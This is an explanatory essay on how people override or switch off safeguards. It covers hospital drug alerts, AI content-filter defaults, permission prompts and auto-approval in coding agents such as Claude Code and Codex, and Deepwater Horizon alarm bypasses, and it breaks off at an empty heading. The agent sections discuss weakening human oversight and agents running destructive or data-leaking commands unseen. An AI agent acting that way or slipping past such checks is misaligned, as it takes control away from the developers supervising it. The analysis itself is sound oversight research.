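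Some hospitals turn the alarms off before any have sounded. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of small monitors that patients wear on the ward, describes projects that disabled the alarms on purpose because earlier experience had shown that they exhausted the nurses.

### Which drug alerts doctors override

Researchers can compare how often prescribers override drug alerts with expert judgements of whether each override was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviewed 23 such studies. In one, outpatient prescribers placed about two million orders between 2009 and 2011 and received 157,483 alerts, of which they overrode 82,889 (52.6%). Reviewers examined 600 of the overrides and judged about half appropriate.

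A similar study at a 793-bed teaching hospital found that prescribers overrode 73.3% of the alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs, and that about 60% of overrides were appropriate. The table gives the results for six types of alert.

| What the alert warns of or suggests | Overridden, outpatients | Overrides judged appropriate, outpatients | Overrides judged appropriate, inpatients |
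|---|---|---|---|
| A substitute from the approved drug list | 85.0% | 57% | 82.5% |
| A change because of the patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 26.4% |
| A change because of weak kidneys | 78.0% | 12% | 2.2% |
| An allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 96.5% |
| An interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 62.0% |
| A duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 98.0% |

Outpatient prescribers overrode kidney alerts and allergy alerts at almost the same rate, but reviewers agreed with 92% of the allergy overrides and only 12% of the kidney ones. Separate studies of each type of alert found a similar contrast. Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) analysed more than 150,000 allergy warnings. Clinicians overrode 77% of the outpatient warnings and 81% of the inpatient ones, and reviewers judged over 96% of the overrides appropriate. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*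 (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that providers overrode 78.2% of kidney alerts, and that only 29.4% of the overrides that reviewers checked were appropriate.

Allergy alerts often depend on old or inaccurate records. A common reason for overriding one is that the patient has already taken the drug without a reaction, which the doctor can learn by asking. Poor kidney function is harder to notice in a patient who seems well, so an alert about it is more likely to give the doctor new information.

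Doctors may override some alerts because the software shows them to the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists an alert meant to make staff check a patient's medicines on admission to hospital. It also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the patient's record, and that doctor could do nothing useful except dismiss it.

### Two alerts, each overridden nine times in ten

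Two alerts can have the same override rate even when doctors are right to override one far more often than the other. Suppose a hospital has an allergy alert and a kidney alert. Each appears 1,000 times in a year, and doctors override each one 900 times. Reviewers find that 96% of the allergy overrides were right, but only 30% of the kidney overrides were. Suppose also that the doctors were right every time they accepted an alert.

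| | Allergy alert | Kidney alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 100 | 100 |
| Overridden rightly | 864 | 270 |
| Overridden wrongly | 36 | 630 |
| Alerts that doctors should have accepted | 136 | 730 |
| Share of those that they did accept | 74% | 14% |

Only 14% of the allergy alert's warnings call for a change, and doctors act on three-quarters of those. For the kidney alert, 73% of warnings call for a change, but doctors override most of those. Both alerts have an override rate of 90%, so a hospital that used this figure to decide which alerts to remove would treat them the same. Removing the allergy alert would spare doctors 864 needless interruptions but lose 100 useful corrections. Removing the kidney alert would spare them only 270 needless interruptions and end any chance of it preventing the 630 mistakes.

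The hospital could tell the two alerts apart by checking just 50 random overrides of each. It could expect to find about two wrong decisions for the allergy alert and about 35 for the kidney alert.

### How often doctors override interaction alerts

Researchers have studied drug interaction alerts more than most other kinds. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and estimated that physicians override 90% of these alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, put the rate at 79.8%. Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues (2022), in *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reported rates from 55% to 98% across 34 studies, without pooling them. The largest of those studies covered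 more than three million alerts at ten American sites, where prescribers overrode 91%.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital. In the 2024 review, an estimated 100% of the variation between studies (the I² statistic) reflected real differences instead of chance. Hospitals buy different drug-interaction databases, show different shares of the interactions and display them in different ways. At the hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, for example, warnings stopped 54.2% of the prescriptions they flagged, while milder reminders stopped 1%.

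Studies also define an override differently. Villa Zapata and colleagues list two studies that each covered 24,849 interaction alerts over 36 months at two sites in Massachusetts. These are almost certainly the same alerts, yet prescribers overrode 60% of them in one study and 55% in the other. Unless someone miscopied a number, the two teams must have counted overrides differently.

Some overrides are postponements. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which users overrode 59.6% of the time. In 38% of these overrides, users said they would measure the blood pressure again. Remeasuring is sensible before changing a patient's treatment, and a doctor who does it has read the alert.

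Override rates can be high even when nobody can click past an alert without thinking. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a Japanese hospital where physicians had to ask a pharmacist for a password, which changed daily, to override an interaction alert. They still overrode 65.3% of the alerts. The pharmacist had told them why the combination was dangerous, so they must have decided that the patient needed both drugs, or at least that the risk was acceptable.

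### How reviewers decide whether an override was right

Reviewers usually first write criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines, earlier research and their own clinical experience. They then take a sample of overrides and use each patient's record to check the doctor's stated reason against the criteria. For example, if the doctor wrote that the patient had tolerated the combination before, the record should show earlier prescriptions for both drugs. Pharmacists do much of this work, sometimes with physicians or nurses, and they settle disagreements by discussion.

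Reviewers within a study tend to agree. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts* reports kappa values between 0.79 and 0.97. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and a value of 1 is perfect agreement. But reviewers who share the same criteria can still disagree with a team that uses different ones.

The 24,849 Massachusetts alerts may be an example. The outpatient study in the table seems to include them, because it covers the same three years, has about the same number of interaction alerts and reports the same 60% override rate. Its reviewers judged only 12% of the interaction overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs*, which also covered 24,849 alerts in those years, judged 68.2% appropriate. It reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, whose decisions one would expect to be worse than average.

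The 12% comes from a table in the 2020 review and could be a copying error. However, *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) also reports that interaction alerts had the highest share of inappropriate overrides in the outpatient study. If both figures are right, the choice of criteria and sample can change the result more than fivefold. O'Sullivan and colleagues found an even wider spread across the whole literature, where the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

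One of the most common override reasons, "will monitor", is probably a source of disagreement among reviewers. A strict reviewer might accept it only if the doctor then ordered the right blood test, while a lenient one might accept the promise alone. Villa Zapata and colleagues are concerned about such reasons in outpatient care, where patients may have little follow-up.

Overrides can also be judged by whether a reviewer would have changed the prescription. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a teaching hospital, of which prescribers overrode 88.2%. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused half of all the alerts. The software checked for interactions over too long a period, so it could flag drugs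 that posed no danger to the patient at the time. Correcting one rule might therefore lower the override rate considerably, even if prescribers were no more careful than before.

Reviewers should also look at accepted alerts. A doctor who obeys a false alert may deprive a patient of a drug they need, and a low override rate would make this look like success. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 200 alerts that doctors overrode and 182 that they did not, and found that only 28 of the 382, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. Most of the alerts that doctors did not override were therefore irrelevant. The researchers deliberately chose drugs whose alerts doctors often override, so the share of relevant alerts may be higher across all drugs.

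### Whether wrong overrides harm patients

An override is called appropriate if the decision was sound, even if the patient is later harmed. Villa Zapata and colleagues cite a study in which harm from drugs followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. If inappropriate decisions caused the whole difference, the 630 inappropriate kidney overrides in the example would cause about 32 extra cases of harm in a year, and the 36 inappropriate allergy overrides about two. But sicker patients may explain part of the difference, because they take more drugs and their doctors face harder choices.

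Randomised trials can avoid this problem by comparing care with and without alerts. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found seven such trials and one other controlled study, with 43,413 patients in total. Interaction alerts roughly doubled the odds that prescribers followed the alert's advice or otherwise changed the prescription. The estimated odds of a harmful interaction were 14% lower with alerts, but this reduction was not statistically significant. The uncertainty runs from 44% lower to 34% higher, which is too wide to show either that the alerts prevent harm or that they are useless.

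It does weaken the assumption that each override leaves a patient less protected. If interaction alerts seldom prevent harm even when doctors see them, persuading doctors to accept more of them may achieve little. The evidence is better for drug alerts in general. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, which also covers warnings about doses and allergies, found moderately strong evidence that computerised prescribing with alerts reduces medication errors, and weaker evidence that it prevents harm.

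### What counts as alert fatigue

Hospitals often blame alert fatigue for high override rates, but researchers seldom measure it. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for physicians and found only one with a measurable definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ten reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Two of the 22 covered AI software that predicts sepsis or other sudden deterioration in hospital patients. Both included acceptance rates among their measures, but not the appropriateness of overrides.

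Measuring alert fatigue by the number of alerts assumes that more alerts cause more fatigue, which is one of the things researchers want to find out. The override rate doesn't distinguish fatigue from good judgement, as the allergy alerts show.

Some researchers instead ask staff how alarms affect them. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, 70 nurses at a German university hospital completed a questionnaire. Scores did not differ significantly between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked less, although the first group presumably heard more alarms. The sample was small, and nurses' feelings about alarms may not predict whether they will respond to the next one. People who have stopped relying on alerts may even report very little fatigue. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*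 said of the hospital's ineffective alerts that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations of alert fatigue against the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. One is overload, in which people have too much information to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. The records covered about 1.3 million reminders, such as those for vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts.

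The results partly supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. The finding on repeats may overstate their effect, because low acceptance probably also causes repeats. A clinician who gives the vaccine will not see that reminder again soon, while one who declines it may see it at every visit.

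Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders among 46 clinicians and did not find the decline in acceptance over time that desensitisation would predict. They cite an earlier study that did find a decline, in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The override rate for a newer alert was also steady. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. The yearly override rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, but it varied much more between specialties, from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology.

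The patient's history probably explains much of that gap. Of the 882 overrides, 845 were for patients whose records showed earlier use of such a painkiller. When there was no earlier use, clinicians overrode 37 of 949 alerts, or 4%. Clinicians who dismissed alerts by reflex would be unlikely to treat the two groups so differently. The overrides may still have been wrong, since a drug that a patient has taken without trouble can cause harm later.

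Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a change over time. A hospital would first measure how often staff respond appropriately to an alert, whether by correctly accepting it or correctly overriding it. Alert fatigue would be a statistically significant and lasting fall from that level, after allowing for other causes such as a seasonal rise in workload. In the example, doctors respond appropriately to 96% of the allergy alerts and 37% of the kidney alerts. If the kidney figure had been 37% from the first week, the doctors may never have understood or believed the alert, and explaining it more clearly might help. If the figure had fallen from 80% to 37%, fatigue would be a better explanation.

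Ray and colleagues call these ideas "hypothetical" and say they need testing. The method would also take a lot of work, because someone has to judge a fresh sample of responses every few months by the same criteria. It also depends on measuring the starting level before fatigue sets in, and it may be too late to do that for many existing alerts. In the New York records, the median clinician accepted practically no drug alerts in any year of the study. A group that already overrides every alert can't respond any less, so the proposed measure would detect no fatigue among them.

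## AI products: content filters and permission prompts

Hospital reviewers can check whether an override was right by comparing it with the patient's record. AI companies also keep detailed records, but most of their published figures count settings and clicks and don't measure whether each decision was right. They publish very little about content filters, and any count of filter use would mostly reflect the default setting. Anthropic has published much more about its coding agent, whose users approve almost every command it asks to run but interrupt it more often as they gain experience.

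### What stays on when a filter is off

AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with building a weapon. Customers have no setting that removes this training. Content filters, which customers can often adjust, are a separate layer, and so are an agent's permission prompts.

Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for app developers, describes two sets of filters for Gemini models. Core protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation and cyberattacks, are always on. Configurable filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, and the developer chooses how strict each one is.

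A developer who runs Gemini with the configurable filters off therefore still has the model's training and the core protections. Google's *Safety settings* says the filters are currently off by default because of "the model's inherent safety".

The base-rate formula gives this argument some support. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. If one answer in 100 is harmful, about 48% of the filter's blocks are correct. If better training cuts harmful answers to one in 1,000, only about 8% of its blocks are correct. A developer who then turns the filter off may be responding to an improvement in the model, since the filter itself hasn't changed. But Google doesn't say how often its models produce harmful text that the filters would have caught, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the default setting removes.

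### How the default decides the figure

In late 2025, Google listed two defaults for its configurable filters. For older models, the filters blocked content with a medium or high probability of being harmful, while for newer stable models they blocked nothing. The filters are now off by default for Gemini 2.5 and all later models.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 apps, 900 have never touched the filter settings, 60 have chosen to block harmful content and 40 have chosen not to. Changing the default from blocking to off raises the share of apps with the filter off from 4% to 94%, although no developer has changed their mind. The developers of the 900 apps may not know that the setting exists.

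A developer can also lose a filter by upgrading to a newer model, because an app that relied on the old default would stop filtering unless someone set a threshold. The documentation could add to the confusion. Google's *Safety and content filters*, for cloud customers, lists "off" as the default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onward, but a reference list further down still marks medium blocking as the default.

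Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and applies default safety policies to all of them except Whisper, which transcribes speech. For text, the default threshold for hateful content is medium severity in both requests and answers, according to Microsoft. Any customer can make the filters stricter or looser, but under rules Microsoft published in late 2025, customers needed approval to turn them partly or fully off. Only "managed customers" could apply for full control, and the company was not accepting new ones.

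Developers who buy directly from OpenAI start without an adjustable filter of this kind. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the company's free moderation tool but suggests that developers may prefer to build their own filter. The tool returns scores for different kinds of harm, and the developer's program has to act on them. OpenAI also runs its own checks. Its *Safety checks* explains that the company may hold back an answer while it examines a suspicious request, and may cut off an individual user after a clear violation.

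| Provider | What happens if the customer does nothing | What a count of unfiltered customers would mostly reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini 2.5 and later) | Configurable filters are off | How many never changed the default |
| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | Filters are on | How many Microsoft allowed to turn them off |
| OpenAI (direct) | No adjustable filter until the developer adds one | How many never added one |

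Two developers could use the same OpenAI model and leave every setting alone, yet a survey could count only one as using content filters, because one bought the model from Microsoft, which has different default settings. Likewise, the absence of filters in a Gemini app doesn't show what its developer decided about them, since the developer may have kept the defaults.

None of the three companies publishes the share of customers who turn filters off. A useful figure would count customers who changed the default and separate those who made the filter stricter from those who made it looser. It would also distinguish between two of Google's settings. "Off" ends the filtering and returns no ratings, while "block none" lets everything through but still sends the app a rating of each answer's likely harm. Google recommends "block none" to developers who have their own moderation, which may be stricter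 than Google's. Counting both settings as unfiltered would group these developers with those who have no moderation.

### Household filters and teenagers' accounts

There are better figures for consumer filters, and they show how much a default can matter. Britain's four largest broadband companies agreed to ask new customers whether they wanted a filter that blocks websites unsuitable for children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, reported in 2014 that 5% of BT's new customers, 8% of Sky's and 4% of Virgin Media's had taken one. At TalkTalk, which had offered a filter for longer, 36% had.

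Sky then began turning its filter on for customers who had not made a choice. In late 2015, Ofcom put use among Sky's customers at 30% to 40%. The two Sky figures may not cover the same groups, and both are more than a decade old. But parents' opinion of the filter is unlikely to have changed that much in about a year.

Meta began placing teenagers on Instagram in restricted accounts in 2024. In April 2025 it reported that 97% of those aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions. Teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen them, so the 97% includes those who wanted looser restrictions but could not get permission. It leaves out any who avoided the restrictions by giving a false age.

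Parental controls on chatbots are more like the British filters before Sky changed its default, because parents have to act to turn them on. In ChatGPT, for example, parents have to link their account to their teenager's before they can set limits. There seem to be no uptake figures for these controls comparable to Ofcom's. If uptake is low, the extra setup step could explain much of it, regardless of what parents think of the controls.

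### What Claude Code users approve

The first five rows of Anthropic's figures for Claude Code come from the company's August 2026 announcement of auto mode. The last two come from its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a February study of how people supervise the agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops because it has finished, it has a question or the user has interrupted it.

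| What Anthropic counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approved permission prompts | Prompts | 97% |
| Rejected plans | Plans that the agent presented for approval | 39% |
| Sessions that began with prompts bypassed | Interactive sessions | 25% |
| Users who had ever bypassed prompts, or silenced them for shell commands | Users | 62% |
| Users who had written an allow-rule for shell commands | Active users of the command-line version, June 2026 | 49.5% |
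| Sessions with full auto-approval | Sessions of new users, then of experienced ones | About 20%, then over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | Turns of new users, then of experienced ones | 5%, then about 9% |

Anthropic argues from the first two rows that people approve commands by reflex. The same users refuse only 3% of commands but send back 39% of plans, so they are willing to disagree with the agent.

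Developers have good reasons to treat plans and requests to run commands differently. They see a plan before the work starts, in ordinary language, and may reject it just because they prefer another approach. Changing it then takes little effort and may save hours. A request to run a command interrupts the work, and refusing a harmless one only delays it. Someone who read both with equal care would probably still reject plans far more often.

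OpenAI's experience shows that a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act without asking. A second AI agent reviews any action that would reach outside. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions from the company's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, or 99%.

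An automated reviewer that examines every request and doesn't get tired approves a larger share than Claude Code's users do. The requests differ between the two products, and the reviewer may approve some that it shouldn't. Even so, Anthropic's experiment, in which testers approved most of the planted commands, is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate.

The approval rate has also risen. Anthropic earlier reported a rate of 93%, so the share of prompts that users refuse has fallen from 7% to 3%, assuming the company counted them in the same way. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have become better at proposing sensible commands. A change in who sees the prompts is a less likely explanation, because the users most willing to approve everything are presumably the first to bypass prompts, which should leave a more careful group and lower the approval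 rate.

Because of those departures, the 97% covers only part of what the agent does. Suppose 100 sessions each contain 40 actions that would normally need permission. If 25 of the sessions run in bypass mode, 1,000 of the 4,000 actions go ahead without a prompt. If allow-rules cover half of the rest, users see 1,500 prompts and refuse 45. Users have then refused about 1% of all the actions, while more than 60% went ahead without a prompt.

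Allow-rules may account for a large part of the real total. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% have broad rules that have nearly the same effect. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of the half who have written a rule. The share of all active users with a very broad rule could therefore be 48%, which is almost everyone who wrote a rule, or about 24%. The share of users with any rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

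### What developers report about their own approvals

Surveys can collect information that logs don't record, such as whether someone read the prompt. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners' permission decisions, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered these questions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third of these respondents said they had become less careful over time. The study warns that this last figure is probably too low because it is self-reported.

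Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents how often they approve seven types of action without close review. The share who often do so ranged from 21% for reading passwords or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Overall, 64% often do so for at least one type, but this figure includes people who are careless only about actions they consider harmless.

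Developers who review an agent's code closely don't seem to review its actions much more closely than other developers do. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Code review can miss a harmful action, such as sending a customer file to the wrong address while fixing a bug, because the action may leave no trace in the finished code.

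Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could injure someone also reported less review than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

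These results don't show that warning people makes them careless. Heavy users may hear about more incidents because they follow the field closely, and developers with strong safeguards elsewhere may feel they can approve more freely. The sample is also unusual, because the researchers recruited people through social media and a paid survey site, and kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, hurried answers and suspected bots.

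### Lost attention or another form of supervision

New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. This rise in full auto-approval looks like a steady loss of protection. It is the pattern we would expect if people stopped reading prompts and then stopped wanting to see them.

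Anthropic's more favourable explanation is that experienced users have stopped approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when it goes wrong. These users do interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

Both trends could also have other causes, some of which Anthropic mentions. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The default at the time required approval for each action, so new users may have approved step by step because they had not yet changed the setting. The people who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since those who disliked the agent or never came to trust it will mostly have stopped using it long before.

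The interruption rate is also hard to interpret because refusing a prompt is another way of stepping in. If a turn contains ten prompts and a user has an independent 3% chance of refusing each one, about 26% of such turns will include at least one refusal. A user who turned off prompts and interrupted 9% of turns instead would be stepping in much less often. Real refusals probably cluster in a few difficult turns, so the actual drop may be smaller. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the share of turns that include a refusal or an interruption.

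Anthropic had its model classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

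Wu and colleagues found a similar order. Of the developers they surveyed, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. They also looked for signs that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with other precautions, and found none. These developers generally approved more actions without close review and were no more likely to use other safeguards.

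Watching an agent also does little to prevent fast mistakes. It can delete a folder in less than a second, before anyone could interrupt it. The longest turns can last over 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. In the practitioners' survey, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents, but 40.2% said they let them run with little active monitoring, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. A check at the end can find a faulty program, but it comes too late to stop a password leak.

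The evidence so far suggests that experienced users supervise the agent mainly to keep the work on course. Anthropic's figures are consistent with people becoming better at noticing a bad approach while paying less attention to dangerous commands. A single interruption rate would not distinguish these two skills, and someone could be good at one and poor at the other.

Several kinds of data would help separate the two explanations. Anthropic could follow the same users from their first session onward and compare tasks of similar difficulty, to remove the effects of which users stay and which tasks they attempt. It could also check whether users interrupt more often just before risky actions than before routine ones. The most direct test would be to repeat the planted-command experiment in sessions without permission prompts, using actions that look dangerous but do nothing. If experienced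 users stopped a much larger share of these actions in time than the testers caught through prompts, the favourable reading would be right.

A falling interruption rate would be as ambiguous as a rising one. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have paid less attention, but they also had less to correct. California's counts of self-driving takeovers were ambiguous in the same way.

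### Figures from other companies

No other maker of coding agents has published comparable figures. Trębacz and colleagues report that frequent prompts lead Codex users to switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox, or to write overly broad rules. Within OpenAI, they found that a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with "python", but they don't give a percentage. Their findings still suggest that Claude Code users write broad rules in response to permission prompts in general, not to something specific to Anthropic's product.

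Most of the tokens (short pieces of words) that the Codex desktop app processes within OpenAI come from sessions with automatic review. This is OpenAI's only measure of how its staff use the different modes. But one long session can use as many tokens as hundreds of short ones, so a small group of heavy users could produce this result while most staff still approved actions by hand.

An employer can also stop staff from turning a safeguard off. In a configuration for its own deployment, OpenAI permits only modes that keep Codex inside the sandbox. If nobody there uses Full Access, that reflects the company's rule and isn't evidence of how staff feel about prompts.

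*AI Agent Autonomy*, by Jellyfish Research, uses records of Claude Code sessions from customers of the company, which measures the productivity of software teams. It counts a turn as low-supervision if the human is active for at most 30% of the time. Only 9% of the shorter turns met this definition, compared with 83% of the longest 0.1%. Much of this difference results from how turns are defined. A turn ends when the human steps in, so it can only become very long if the human mostly stays out of it. The difference is therefore weak evidence that people choose to leave the agent alone on its biggest tasks. The records also don't show whether a user interrupted to stop a mistake or to add information.

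The maker's design can also change the figures. Cursor, another coding tool, introduced a mode in which a classifier handles many of the approvals. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* presents it as a way to work for longer with fewer prompts. In *Run mode not respected*, on the company's forum, Paul_Boudreaux complained that approving one command could switch a user to the new mode for everything, because the box that enabled it was already ticked. Cursor replied that the box was "an intentional nudge". A later count of users in that mode would include people who only meant to run one command.

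Anthropic's figures will also be harder to compare, because new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode since August 14, 2026, unless the user had chosen another default. Before that, people who worked without prompts had usually chosen to. A later rise in sessions without prompts would mostly show that people had kept the new default.

### People who leave

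A product's switch-off rate can fall sharply when users leave for a rival without the safeguard. Suppose 200 of an agent's 1,000 users bypass its permission prompts, and 100 of those 200 leave for a rival without prompts. The bypass rate falls from 20% to about 11%, although nobody is better protected.

Most developers can easily switch tools because they already use more than one. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 91% of respondents used at least two AI coding tools and 74% used at least three. Someone might use a cautious agent for small edits and a more permissive one for long tasks. The cautious agent's company would see a user who never bypasses a prompt, while the other company would see the same person bypass every one. Only the user, or perhaps an employer, could combine the two records.

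An even less visible option for customers who object to content filters is to download a publicly released model and run it on their own computers. The company they left sees only that their requests have stopped, which could equally mean that the project ended, the price was too high or a competitor's model was better.

A company could roughly estimate how often blocked requests lead customers to leave by comparing how many leave soon after a block with how many similar, unblocked customers leave over the same period. The comparison could mislead, because people who frequently trigger filters may differ from other customers in other ways. The company could also ask departing customers why they left, although those who wanted harmful material are unlikely to say so.

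The risk of losing users also affects how companies build safeguards. OpenAI argues that people bypass defences that are slow or noisy, so it accepted that its AI code reviewer would miss somewhat more problems in order to raise fewer false alarms. This may well protect more people overall, but a low switch-off rate would not show the additional problems missed.

### Safeguards the provider can't see

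Logs can also make users look less protected than they are. A developer may bypass every prompt in an isolated test environment with no passwords, customer data or connection to anything important. Another may do the same on a laptop that can reach the company's live database. Both sessions add one to the bypass count, but only the second puts much at risk. Several practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they pay less attention to prompts in a controlled environment, which is reasonable if the isolation works.

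Many developers add protections of their own. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% restricted what their agents could access, and 50% required extra human review of high-risk changes. Only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would have trouble finding out afterwards what an unsupervised agent had done.

Some developers write safety rules into the instruction files that their agents read. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study that found security-related content in 14.8% of 2,303 such files. These rules rely on the model to follow them, so they give less protection than a permission setting that denies access, even if an instruction such as "never touch the live database" works nearly every time. A survey that counted both rules and settings as safeguards would overstate how many developers have a real block in place.

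To estimate how common safeguards are overall among agents that its customers build, Anthropic had its model examine nearly a million actions and judge from the context how each agent was supervised. About 80% of the actions appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

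These estimates could be wrong in either direction. When Anthropic checked the classifications, it found that the model sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so it treats the figures for human oversight as upper limits. But a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic can't see. The sample counts actions, so an agent that makes thousands of small edits affects the estimates far more than one that sends a single payment.

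People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. This may be because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and because experienced users take on more of the complex work. If complex tasks also carry more risk, an average over all actions will overstate how often a person is involved when something could go badly wrong.

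## What accident investigations and compulsory reports add

Averages over thousands of sessions or drivers reveal little about the rare cases when something goes badly wrong. Accident investigators work backwards from those cases. By taking testimony and examining equipment, they can often find out who switched a safeguard off and why, but not how often the same decision does no harm. Some regulators require companies to report figures on ordinary use, as California did for self-driving tests and the European Union does for speed assistance.

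### Gas alarms on the Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, gas escaped from an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that Transocean operated for BP, killing eleven people. Three months later, Mike Williams, a technician from the rig, testified that the general alarm was "inhibited". According to Claims Journal (2010), Williams said managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning.

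The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes a standard practice on the Deepwater Horizon of inhibiting certain gas detectors, so that they still reported gas to the control panel but sounded no alarm. Someone in a control room had to activate the general alarm separately, by hand, to warn everyone on board. *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, published by the maritime news site gCaptain, defends inhibiting detectors in places such as a welding shop, where smoke is normal.

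Enough other detectors were working to warn the bridge. The officer on watch knew of several gas alarms before the first explosion, but the crew did not sound the general alarm, although their procedures called for it once two detectors had gone off. The crew also did not shut down the engines, which may have ignited some of the gas. Transocean had not trained the bridge crew to do so or told them when it was necessary. The Coast Guard thought that an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms, though it could also have let the rig drift and damage its connection to the well. On this evidence, the inhibited detectors probably mattered less than the lack of instructions.

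The crew had also bypassed an automatic shutdown. The control panel for the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well in an emergency, was in an enclosure kept at raised air pressure to keep gas out. If the pressure fell, the system cut the power so that nothing inside could ignite gas. Opening the panel's doors also cut the power, which was a nuisance, so the crew left the shutdown in bypass. A crew member told the chief electrician that it had been that way for five years and that "the entire fleet runs them in bypass".

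Investigators could not conclusively identify what ignited the gas, and the rig sank, so nobody knows whether this bypass contributed to the disaster. The Coast Guard still blamed Transocean for allowing its crew to inhibit alarms and bypass shutdowns, and for lacking an effective safety management system. Seven months before the explosion, auditors working for BP had found faults that disabled the fire and gas detection system at the driller's station, but the two drillers on duty did not know about them. A count of deliberately disabled safeguards would have missed those faults.

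### A heart monitor in Boston

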